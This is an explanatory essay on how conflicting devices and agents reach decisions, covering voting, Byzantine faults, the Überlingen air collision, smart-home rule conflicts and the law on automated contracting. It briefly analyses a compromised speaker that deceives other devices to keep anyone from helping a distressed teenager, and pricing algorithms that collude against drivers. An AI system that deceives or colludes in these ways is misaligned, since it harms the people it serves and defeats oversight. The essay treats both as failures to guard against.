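A person can often overrule a device they distrust, but when two devices disagree and nobody is watching, they need a rule to settle the disagreement. Whoever writes that rule decides which device counts for more. The rule might rank the devices, give each one a vote or let one decide for all of them, and each method fails under some conditions. In aviation, contradictory rules about which system to obey contributed to a collision that killed 71 people.

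### Five objects and a teenager

Ko and Jin tell a fictional story about Peter, a fourteen-year-old, with four endings that test such rules in different ways. They describe the story as a probe, not a prediction.

Peter's five objects are a desk and a cafeteria tray at school, a lamp and a bed at home, and a phone he carries between them. In the version that goes well, other children are bullying him and he has told nobody. For three days the tray goes back almost full, so its program queries the desk, which has recorded slower typing and less leaning in during group work. The phone has recorded an 80 per cent drop in messages, and the bed has recorded him falling asleep at two in the morning. The objects exchange estimates of the probability that something is wrong, which range from 70 to 90 per cent. They vote four to one to act and choose the gentlest option, a message telling his parents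 that he might be going through a difficult time.

In the false alarm, the objects collect the same readings and send the same message, but Peter has only taken up a competitive game. He skips lunch to practise, eats energy bars, reads strategy guides under the desk, and talks to his friends by voice instead of text. Although the readings are all correct, the conclusion is wrong. Peter feels betrayed and starts leaving his phone in his locker.

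The phone and the bed are deadlocked. The phone has detected a lot of late-night messaging, and the bed has detected restless sleep and a fast heartbeat. The tray votes with the phone, the desk votes with the bed, and the lamp abstains.

In the last version, Peter buys a smart speaker, and the lamp and the bed vote to let it join because they can't detect tone of voice. The speaker's program secretly serves an outsider who wants to keep anyone from stepping in. Whenever the bed reports a raised heart rate, the speaker reports that Peter sounds relaxed.

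### Ranking, voting and averaging

The simplest rule is to rank the devices in advance. If the bed outranks the phone on questions of health, the deadlock ends and Peter's parents get a message. But somebody has to draw up a ranking for every kind of question, and a ranking does the most damage when the top device is faulty. If the speaker ranked first on tone of voice because it had the only suitable microphone, its report that Peter sounded fine would stand even if it was wrong.

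A veto is a strong form of ranking, and the Shapley–Shubik index, from the study of voting, measures its strength. The index assumes that voters join a coalition one at a time in random order. The voter who turns it into a winning coalition is pivotal, and a voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. If any three of Peter's five objects can together send the message, each has an index of 1/5. If three must agree and one of them must be the phone, the phone's index rises to 3/5 and each of the others falls to 1/10.

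A designer can also create a veto by accident. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues calculated the index for a job with three steps. Any of three agents could do the first two steps, but only one could do the last. That agent had an index of 1 and the other two had 0. Peter's phone links his school with his home, so if only the phone could send the message, it would have a veto in practice, whatever the voting rule.

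A majority vote needs no ranking of the objects, but it needs their mistakes to be independent. If each of the five objects is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. In the false alarm, the game caused all the mistakes, so the majority was little more reliable than a single object. Ko and Jin point to a similar problem in child-welfare screening, where individually valid risk factors can combine into a confident but wrong assessment.

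Counting votes also ignores each object's confidence. Suppose two objects each put the probability that Peter is in distress at 90 per cent, and three each put the probability that he isn't at 60 per cent. A majority vote would conclude that he isn't. But if the estimates are independent and accurate, and distress was as likely as not beforehand, the odds can be multiplied. The first two objects give 81 to 1 for distress (9 × 9), and the other three give about 3.4 to 1 against it (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), so the combined evidence favours distress by 24 to 1. Weighting votes by confidence would give the right answer here, but a compromised device could report complete confidence every time.

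Averaging the estimates has the same weakness. In Ko and Jin's last version, the tray reports 85 per cent confidence that something is wrong and the speaker reports 20. The average, 52.5 per cent, is below the threshold for acting. Using the median, the middle value, limits how far one device can shift the result. If the five honest devices report 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, adding the speaker's 20 lowers the average from 80 to 70 but the median only to 77.5. As long as fewer than half the devices are dishonest, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest estimates.

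In the deadlock, the phone's estimate of distress is about 10 per cent and the bed's is 90, so both the average and the median are 50. Two devices with no evidence at all might produce the same figure. The objects then need a default, and the costs of the two possible mistakes can supply one. If missing real distress would be four times as bad as a false alarm, a message is worth sending when

4 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

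where p is the probability of distress. This holds whenever p is above 20 per cent, so at 50 the objects should send it. The rule breaks the tie without deciding which device is right. But somebody has to choose the number four, and Peter, who felt betrayed when the objects reported him over a game, might choose a lower one than his parents would.

Bidding determined which thermostats ran in the Olympic Peninsula trial, but it doesn't suit this question because the objects have conflicting information about a fact and have nothing to buy from one another.

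### Electing a leader

Networks of clocks solve a simpler version of the problem by choosing one clock for the rest to follow. Under the Precision Time Protocol, a standard for synchronising machines in places such as factories and power networks, each clock that could lead announces its qualities. Every device compares the clocks first by a priority number that an administrator has set, then by class, accuracy and stability, then by a second priority number, and finally by unique identifier. Because the devices all make the same comparison, they normally pick the same clock. If that clock stops sending announcements, they choose again.

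This suits clocks because it often matters more that they agree than which one they follow. It suits Peter's objects less well because the phone, as the only object in both places, would probably win, and the deadlock would end with nobody telling his parents, even if the bed was right.

The method also relies on what candidates report about themselves, so a faulty clock that reports excellent accuracy can win, and so could the compromised speaker. If the link between school and home failed, each side might choose its own leader. Many distributed databases prevent this by requiring a leader to have votes from more than half of all the machines, so two isolated machines out of five can't elect one, but they also can't make any new decisions until the link returns.

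### Arguments between devices

A vote or an average discards the reasons behind each device's conclusion. Lippi, Mamei and colleagues (2018) propose in *An Argumentation-based Perspective over the Social IoT* that devices exchange those reasons. They imagine "speaking objects", which are sensors that can report a whole event, such as a bicycle crossing on a red light, and "hearing objects", which are actuators that can work towards a goal instead of just following commands.

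Formally, a debate is a pair (AR, Attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and Attacks ⊆ AR × AR records which argument attacks which. For example, the argument that somebody left a window open can attack the argument that the air conditioner is faulty, because it gives another explanation for the warm room. An argument has a claim and premises that support it. To pick a winner automatically, the designer gives each premise a weight and adds up the weights.

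In one of Lippi and colleagues' examples, Walter, an elderly man with chronic lung disease, starts coughing while home alone. His phone picks up the cough and his wristband detects a rising heart rate, which suggests a respiratory crisis. The cameras have recorded him eating peanuts, punching his own chest and trying to vomit, which suggests choking. He needs different help in each case. If every premise has equal weight, the choking explanation prevails by three premises to two.

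The result depends on whether the designer counts the punching and the attempt to vomit as one premise or two. One camera reported both, and both are reactions to the same discomfort. Counting them as one premise produces a tie. Lippi and colleagues suggest giving background knowledge more weight than new observations, which could be wrong, but this might favour the lung disease over the peanuts. Readers can easily inspect the disagreement when it is expressed in numbers, but they can't tell from the numbers which weights are correct.

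The devices also have to agree on the rules of the debate or accept an arbiter. At a crossroads, the traffic light is an obvious arbiter between driverless cars. In another example, a car whose passenger is late for work asks a light to stay green for 30 more seconds, and the light persuades a second car to turn right instead of waiting. This works if both cars report their needs honestly, but a maker could sell more cars by programming them to report that they are late every morning. A home has no obvious arbiter, and if its devices rely on one, they can't settle disputes when it breaks down.

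Argument would help Peter's objects by showing that they had partly answered different questions. The phone's premise is that he is in touch with his friends, and the bed's is that he sleeps badly and his heart races. Both can be true, since a boy can message his friends all night and still be miserable. Argument could do more than any other rule to resolve the deadlock, but it also needs the most disclosure, and platform terms and health-data restrictions stop the objects from exchanging their evidence.

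### Reputation

Devices can use past performance to decide which other devices to believe, as people often do with each other. Researchers have used this idea to build trust scores for the Social Internet of Things, which treats devices as having relationships somewhat like those in a human social network. In 2014 Michele Nitti, Roberto Girau and Luigi Atzori proposed that each device should rate others based on its own interactions with them and on ratings from devices connected to both.

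A simple score for a device with s correct reports out of n is (s + 1) / (n + 2). A new device starts at 1/2, and a device with 98 correct reports out of 98 has 99/100. The score is useful only if somebody eventually finds out whether each report was true. Nearby devices can check a thermometer's reading within minutes, but it could be months before Peter's objects can check whether he was unhappy, if they ever can.

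A patient attacker can exploit the score too. If the speaker sends 98 true reports and then a false one when it matters, its score falls only to 99/101, or about 98 per cent. A device with a bad record may also be able to leave the network and rejoin under a new name.

The devices need a way to treat newcomers that have no record yet. One option is to use a newcomer's relationships with other devices, such as a shared location or owner. A network that trusted devices with the same owner would have given the speaker high trust at the start, because Peter bought it himself. Ko and Jin list other possible defences, including a probation period and checks against related signals, such as comparing the speaker's report of a calm voice with the bed's heart-rate data.

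They also describe an attack on reputation. The speaker floods the group with false reports that Peter is crying until the other objects learn to discount evidence from sound and miss a real crisis. A separate score for each device would limit the harm, because the group would stop trusting this speaker but could still use evidence from another microphone.

### How many liars a group can tolerate

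A compromised device can send contradictory messages to different devices. Computer scientists say a device has a Byzantine fault if it may send any message to any other device. "Liar" is a convenient short name for such a device, whether it has been hacked or is merely broken. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the standard analysis.

Suppose the lamp sends its vote to the desk and the bed, and each then relays what it received to the other. The honest devices must all record the same vote for the lamp, and if the lamp is honest, they must record the vote it sent.

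1. The lamp honestly votes to act, and the bed is a liar. The desk hears "act" from the lamp, but the bed claims that the lamp said "wait". The desk has to record "act".
2. The lamp honestly votes to wait, and the desk is a liar. The bed hears "wait" from the lamp, but the desk claims that the lamp said "act". The bed has to record "wait".
3. The lamp is a liar. It sends "act" to the desk and "wait" to the bed, and they truthfully tell each other so.

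When the lamp lies, the desk receives exactly the messages it would have received if the bed were lying, so it records "act". By the same reasoning, the bed records "wait". The desk and the bed are both honest but now disagree, and sending more messages doesn't help, because the lamp can keep sending each of them messages consistent with its earlier ones.

Adding a fourth device solves the problem. The lamp sends its vote to the desk, the bed and the phone, which compare what they received and record the majority vote. If the lamp sends "act" to two of them and "wait" to the third, all three end up with two reports of "act" and one of "wait", so they all record "act". If the lamp sends all three the same vote and the bed misreports it, the desk and the phone each still have two correct reports and one false one.

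In general, a group of n devices can tolerate f liars only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

If n were 3f or less, the devices could be split into three groups of at most f each. Any one group might consist entirely of liars, so the three groups would be in the same position as the three devices above. Tolerating two liars therefore takes at least seven devices.

The bound applies when devices can't prove to one another what a third device sent them. If every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, the bed can show the desk the lamp's signed "wait" and expose the contradiction. Honest devices can then agree despite any number of dishonest ones, as long as messages arrive on time.

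With the speaker, Peter has six objects, so they can tolerate one liar even without signatures. The speaker still does its damage, because it doesn't need to contradict itself. It reports a 20 per cent chance of distress to every object, and they all record that report correctly, with or without a signature. In the false alarm, none of the objects lied, but they still agreed on something false. These methods ensure that devices act on the same record, which is essential for a lock and its backup controller, but they can't ensure that the record is accurate.

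### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. Each carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft by radio and, if a collision is likely, gives the crew a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend. The German accident investigators reconstructed what happened in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), and the US aviation regulator gives a timeline in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* (FAA).

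| Time | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Orders the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 21:34:56 | | TCAS: climb. The crew descends | TCAS: descend. The crew descends |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | Busy with another aircraft | | The crew reports its descent |
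| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision | Collision |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the device "says 'climb'", and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The two devices at Überlingen had coordinated correctly. When one TCAS selects an upward advisory for its own aircraft, it sends the other a message every second that restricts it to downward advisories. A device that has already received such a message selects the opposite direction. Occasionally both devices select the same direction at the same moment, and the one whose radio transponder has the higher address then reverses its selection. At Überlingen both advisories came in the same second, and the Boeing had the higher address, so its device would have reversed its selection if the two had clashed.

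Comparing addresses is an acceptable way to break a tie, even though the address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb. The aircraft will be safe as long as one goes up and the other goes down, so the rule only needs to give the same answer on both aircraft, and two different addresses guarantee that.

The BFU found that the rules on what a crew should do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow an advisory that went against a controller's instruction. Guidance from the European aviation authorities favoured the advisory. The Tupolev's manual described following the controller's orders and looking out of the window as the most important ways of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument.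 The Boeing crew had been trained to put TCAS first, and each crew did what its own training required.

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had obeyed the controller, or if both had obeyed TCAS. The controller gave the Boeing's crew no new instruction, so if they had obeyed only him, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed above the Tupolev, which had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended.

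The two rules were still not equally good, because a controller can miss a conflict. This one was working alone and moving between two screens, and he gave his order late. Maintenance had switched off the visual collision warning on his radar. His telephones were also out of service, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger called him eleven times without getting through. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The TCAS devices did not depend on any of this equipment, and they had exchanged messages about which way each was going. Both had issued their advisories by the time the controller repeated his order, but he didn't know about either, because the automatic link that could have sent them to the ground was not yet in use.

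A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan the year before. A controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft followed its own TCAS instruction to descend. A last-second manoeuvre prevented a collision but seriously injured nine people, according to the FAA.

The international rules changed in November 2003. The British version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. That responsibility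 returns when the crew has resumed its cleared route, or is returning to it with a new clearance, and the controller has acknowledged this.

The device's priority is therefore temporary and covers only one kind of decision. According to *ACAS Bulletin 22*, some pilots had started to turn or change their rate of climb against the controller's instructions after only a traffic warning, or after noticing another aircraft on the display. This was wrong because the controller's instruction binds until TCAS issues a resolution advisory. The limit makes sense because a controller plans several minutes ahead for many aircraft, while TCAS gives its advisory about half a minute before the closest approach. Airliners also carry only one TCAS device, and the rules in 2002 let them fly for up to ten days with it broken.

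In 2002, German rules allowed pilots to disregard a TCAS advisory if they could see the other aircraft and judge for themselves. *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), from the European regulator EASA, warns that some manuals seem to permit the same and insists that crews follow the advisory even in clear weather. A pilot who sees an aircraft may have identified the wrong one, and doesn't know what TCAS has told the other crew to do.

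Engineers also changed the device to cope with crews who disobey. After the first seconds at Überlingen, the best advice would have been to tell the Boeing to climb, since the Tupolev was plainly descending. TCAS could already reverse an advisory, but it was poor at recognising two aircraft descending together at almost the same height. Only the device with the lower address could start a reversal, and at Überlingen that was the Tupolev's. Because of this priority rule, one early proposed fix would have helped in only half the cases of one such type. A later version, published in 2008, can recognise when two aircraft are descending together in this way. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* explains that the next generation, ACAS X, must work with existing devices, because two aircraft can coordinate only if both devices use compatible rules.

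### Conflicting rules in the home

A smart home has more devices than a cockpit, and no international body decides which of them prevails. Suppose a household has one rule that unlocks the front door when the smoke alarm sounds and another that bolts the door whenever it closes. Each rule makes sense by itself, but if the first person to leave during a fire lets the door shut, the second rule bolts it and locks the firefighters out.

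*A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) classifies such clashes. In an actuation conflict, two rules send incompatible commands to the same device, as they do to this door. In an environmental conflict, rules interfere through their effects on the surroundings. For example, one rule opens a window to let out steam, which cools the room, and the thermostat's rule then starts the heating. One rule can also stop another from running by changing a condition it needs.

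Programs can search for these conflicts in advance. One of them, IoTCheck, takes two smart-home apps and maps the states that their devices can be in, such as "smoke, door open, bolt drawn", and the changes that each app can cause. It then works through the possible sequences of events to check whether the apps ever interfere with each other. This method, called model checking, can find a conflict that happens only when events arrive in an unusual order.

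In 2020, Rahmadi Trimananda and colleagues, who developed IoTCheck, counted the conflicts among 267 apps for Samsung's SmartThings system. They found conflicts in nearly 60 per cent of the pairs of apps that used the same device, more than 90 per cent of the pairs that affected each other through the physical surroundings, and around 11 per cent of the pairs that shared a stored variable. These are percentages of pairs that somebody could install together, so they don't show how often conflicts occur in real homes. They do suggest that an owner who uses two apps to control the same lock shouldn't assume that the apps will work together without conflict.

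TAPInspector, a later tool, searches for problems among rules that run at the same time and take a while to finish. It flagged 533 violations in 1,108 apps. The two studies counted different things, so the results don't show whether smart homes became safer in between.

Checking rules two at a time can miss conflicts that involve three or more. On the evening when the household's car failed to charge, for instance, the heating and the charger clashed only because the electricity company had limited their combined power, so a check of pairs could have missed the problem. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as rules are added, because 20 rules form 190 pairs but more than a million groups.

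Even when a program finds a conflict, somebody has to decide which rule prevails. Another tool in the survey lets users rank their apps and group them by situation. An owner could use it to rank the smoke rule above the bolting rule during a fire and below it the rest of the time. As in the aviation rule, the safety device would take priority only when a defined event occurs and give it up afterwards. However, a burglar who can trigger the smoke alarm could use this ranking to open the door.

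### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among several agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, the agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, their goals differ and they work against each other. In collusion, they cooperate successfully, but at the expense of somebody outside the group.

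Überlingen was a case of miscoordination, because everyone wanted the aircraft to miss each other. Any clear rule would have helped, and nobody would have given up anything important by accepting it. The same is true of the smoke rule and the bolting rule if the owner wants both safety and security. Peter's deadlock was also a case of miscoordination, although the objects' shared goal didn't help them agree on the facts.

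The compromised speaker and the household with the guest are both examples of conflict. In the household, more heat for one person meant less charge for another. A tie-breaking rule doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. If the charger always outranks the thermostat, the guest is cold every time and has a reason to bypass the rule with a plug-in heater. The people behind the devices therefore have to accept the ranking, or at least be unable to bypass it.

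Collusion needs a different approach, because methods that help devices agree can also help them collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of the German petrol market, where rival stations use pricing software. Two such programs may each learn that the other will match any price cut, and settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Drivers then pay more, even though there is no conflict between the programs.

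A household could have the same trouble if its charger and heat pump came from companies that both profit from selling electricity. The two devices might coordinate perfectly and never trigger a conflict checker, yet use more power than the owner needs. She would be more likely to notice this on her electricity bill than in the log of the devices' messages to each other.

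## Who answers for what a device decides

Suppose a woman buys a washer-dryer that measures its own detergent and orders more when it runs low. One night the maker sends it a software update with two errors. The first makes the machine order forty bottles instead of four. The second lets the dryer run too hot, and a week later the lint inside it catches fire and the kitchen burns. She is asleep when the machine places the order and at work when the fire starts. Contract law determines whether she has to pay for the detergent, and product liability, the law on harm from defective goods, determines who has to pay for the kitchen.

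### Forty bottles of detergent

We first assume that the house is in Minnesota, which, like every US state except New York, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under the act, a program is an "electronic agent" if somebody uses it to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing them. The washer-dryer and the retailer's ordering system both qualify. Section 14, reproduced in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

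So the owner can't escape the contract merely because she was asleep. Section 14 doesn't specify whom a program binds, but the act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and held that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also thought programs might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

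The name "electronic agent" is misleading, because US agency law doesn't recognise programs as agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of that law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which both must consent and the agent owes the principal loyalty. A program isn't a legal person and can't consent or owe anything, so the *Restatement* treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

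This matters when something goes wrong. A housekeeper told to buy detergent when it ran low would have exceeded his authority by ordering the forty bottles. The owner would still have to pay if she had given the retailer reason to think he could place such orders, perhaps by paying for similar ones before. Otherwise the retailer could claim against the housekeeper, because ordering in her name implied that he had her authority. The retailer would have no such claim against a washer-dryer, which can't give that assurance or pay damages if it is false.

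In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue for applying agency rules to programs. The owner of a device that places orders would then be bound only by those the retailer could reasonably believe she had authorised. The existing rules on mistake can give her similar protection. In US law, a person who made a serious mistake can often cancel a contract if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. An order for forty bottles from a household that normally buys four gives the retailer some reason to suspect a mistake, although no employee will have suspected one if a program took the order.

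Singapore's highest court dealt with this difficulty in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Programs had traded at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange had reversed the trades. The majority asked whether the programmer of the trading software had known of the mistake at any point from when he wrote the software until the trades. They found that he hadn't, so the exchange had no right to reverse them. This approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it works less well for a language model, whose makers may not know what it will offer for detergent.

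UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which takes effect only where a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under article 7, the parties can agree in advance to whom an automated system's actions are attributed. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under article 8, which is optional, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The owner could probably satisfy the first condition, but the second depends on whether forty bottles should make a retailer suspicious.

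It may also be unclear who "uses" the washer-dryer to buy detergent. According to UNCITRAL's guide to the law, relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Some of these factors point to the maker if it chose the retailer, wrote the formula for quantities and takes a commission on every bottle. But the detergent was for the owner's laundry, so a court would probably decide that she was the user. The guide treats automated systems as tools and avoids calling them "autonomous", because the word might imply that they have a will of their own. It also separates attribution from liability, so the owner may not have to pay for the order even if it is attributed to her.

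Both the model law and its guide leave consumer protection law intact, and in the EU that would give the owner an easier way to cancel an order her device placed. She can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. A seller must also get consumers to acknowledge, when they order, that they will have to pay. In January 2019 a Munich court ruled against Amazon's Dash Buttons, which reordered a household product when pressed, partly because the button didn't make this clear. A washer-dryer that orders by itself has no button to label, so the seller would have to argue that the owner's consent during setup was enough.

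Businesses have less protection and more reason to settle such points in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for them, drafted with UNCITRAL's collaboration. The European Law Institute had not approved the text when it was circulated in May.

### A customer's permission and a shop's refusal

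The retailer may not want machines as customers. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and buy things. The users had given the assistant permission, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop.

An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Power Ventures, which had kept accessing Facebook after a formal demand to stop. The court held that this was unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their passwords with the company. In March 2026 a district court applied similar reasoning to Perplexity and granted a preliminary injunction. According to Cooley's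 *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court found that if a website prohibits AI agents, their continued access may be illegal even with the user's permission. Stays prevented the injunction from taking effect.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit reversed the result. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's users accessed Amazon through their own computers, not Perplexity itself. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals for using an AI agent. They ruled only on access under the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, they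 added that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, and telling its users that an unauthorised agent violated terms they had accepted. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that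 Muse can't see passwords or payment details.

On 1 December a judge cut some of Amazon's amended claims against Perplexity but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). At a hearing in November, the judge had indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might also be viable, as Eslinger reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. Both points concern how much Perplexity itself does. The appeals court relied on users reaching Amazon through their own computers, so it could matter where a version of the assistant runs.

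A customer can let an assistant use her account, but she can't override a shop's refusal to admit it, because the shop belongs to somebody else. The August ruling doesn't change this, but it moves the dispute towards the customer. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity isn't responsible, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead. He also expects trouble over how much of the work a provider must do before it becomes the legally relevant actor, because the court didn't say. The owner of the washer-dryer could face the same problem if the machine bought detergent from a shop whose terms ban agents. She would be in breach of terms she may never have read, because of an order she didn't know about.

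### A fire after an update

If the house were in Ireland, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985, would apply. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not a purely financial loss such as a bill for detergent. A manufacturer must compensate people for such harm if a defective product causes it, even if nobody was careless. The owner could claim for damage to the kitchen, but not for the washer-dryer itself.

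The 1985 directive was weak in cases like hers. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product, and a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first supplied the machine. This made it difficult to bring a claim over a safe dryer that became dangerous after an update. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or from the cloud. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The directive also covers a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as remote temperature control for a smart fridge.

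The manufacturer can't use the old defence if the later defect came from something under its control, such as an update or the failure to supply one that the product needs to stay safe. The owner would have a weaker claim if she had refused to install a repair the manufacturer sent. In this case the manufacturer's own update caused the overheating, so it can't defend itself by saying that the defect appeared later.

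She still has to prove that the dryer was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. These rules matter a great deal when the dryer has burned and the remaining evidence is on the manufacturer's server.

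If the maker is outside the EU, the owner can claim against the importer, or in some cases against the company that stored and shipped the machine. When several companies are liable for the same damage, she can recover the full amount from any one of them. A neighbour whose flat also burned could make the same claims. To claim against the owner, the neighbour would normally have to show under national law that the owner was careless, for example by ignoring a recall. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

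The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer places each individual machine on the market when it first supplies that machine in the EU. Two identical washer-dryers bought on the same day in January 2027 could therefore fall under different rules if one had reached the shop in November 2026. The owner of the older one might argue that the update was itself a product, and that the maker supplied it after the deadline. Courts will have to decide whether to accept that argument.

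Each EU country also has to write the directive into its own law by the same date. Ireland's Liability for Defective Products Act 1991, for example, implements the old 1985 directive. Private parties generally can't enforce a directive directly against each other, so in a country that missed the deadline the owner would have to rely on the old national law. Judges would interpret that law to fit the new directive as far as they could, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay. The new directive doesn't bind Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 directive.

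### Data, security and high-risk AI

Other EU laws affect what evidence the owner can get and how safe the machine must be in the first place.

| Law | What it could do for the owner | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Make the manufacturer pay for the kitchen | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Data Act | Give her the machine's readings | Since 12 September 2025; built-in access for products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 |
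| Cyber Resilience Act | Require security updates | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | Require risk controls and logs, if the AI is high-risk | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |

Under the Data Act, the user of a connected product can ask the company that holds its data for a free copy, or have the company send the data to someone else, such as a repairer or an insurer's engineer. Newer products must also give users direct access where this is relevant and technically feasible. The owner could ask for the drum's temperature over the past month. The right covers data that the product generates and readily available data about its use, but not conclusions the company has derived from them. If a program on the server calculated that the lint was harmless, she could get the readings it used but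 might need a court order to get the calculation.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must deal with security weaknesses throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and provide free security updates. Where technically feasible, they must supply these separately from updates that change what the product does. Separate updates would have helped HP printer owners who refused updates so that they could keep using cheap ink. Manufacturers already have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness. Smart locks, alarm systems and home voice assistants are on a list of important products that face stricter checks.

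Neither law would have prevented this fire, because it wasn't caused by an attack. But a product that lacks the security the law requires may be defective. If a burglar had exploited a known weakness to overheat the dryer, the manufacturer couldn't avoid paying just because a criminal was also to blame.

The AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, but most household devices don't qualify. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products. The first group includes systems that infer emotions from people's voices or bodies, so it could include a speaker that judges from a child's tone whether he is unhappy. The second could include AI that shuts off a gas boiler when it detects a dangerous fault, because gas appliances need an independent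 safety check before sale. The washer-dryer probably falls into neither group.

### The responsibility gap

The washer-dryer's two errors were ordinary programming mistakes, so it is easy to see who made them. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns from use. Suppose the dryer learns how long to run from how often its owner restarts it. After she dries heavy towels for a month, the program lengthens every cycle, and a load of thin shirts overheats. No programmer set that cycle length, and the owner restarted the dryer only to get her towels dry.

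In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that such machines produce harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument can be put as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict and influence its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of some learning machines can't predict or influence their behaviour well enough to have that control.
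3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of what these machines do.

Matthias thought society couldn't realistically give up learning machines, so it would have to deal with the responsibility gap. His examples go beyond household appliances and include a lift that learns from the traffic in its building.

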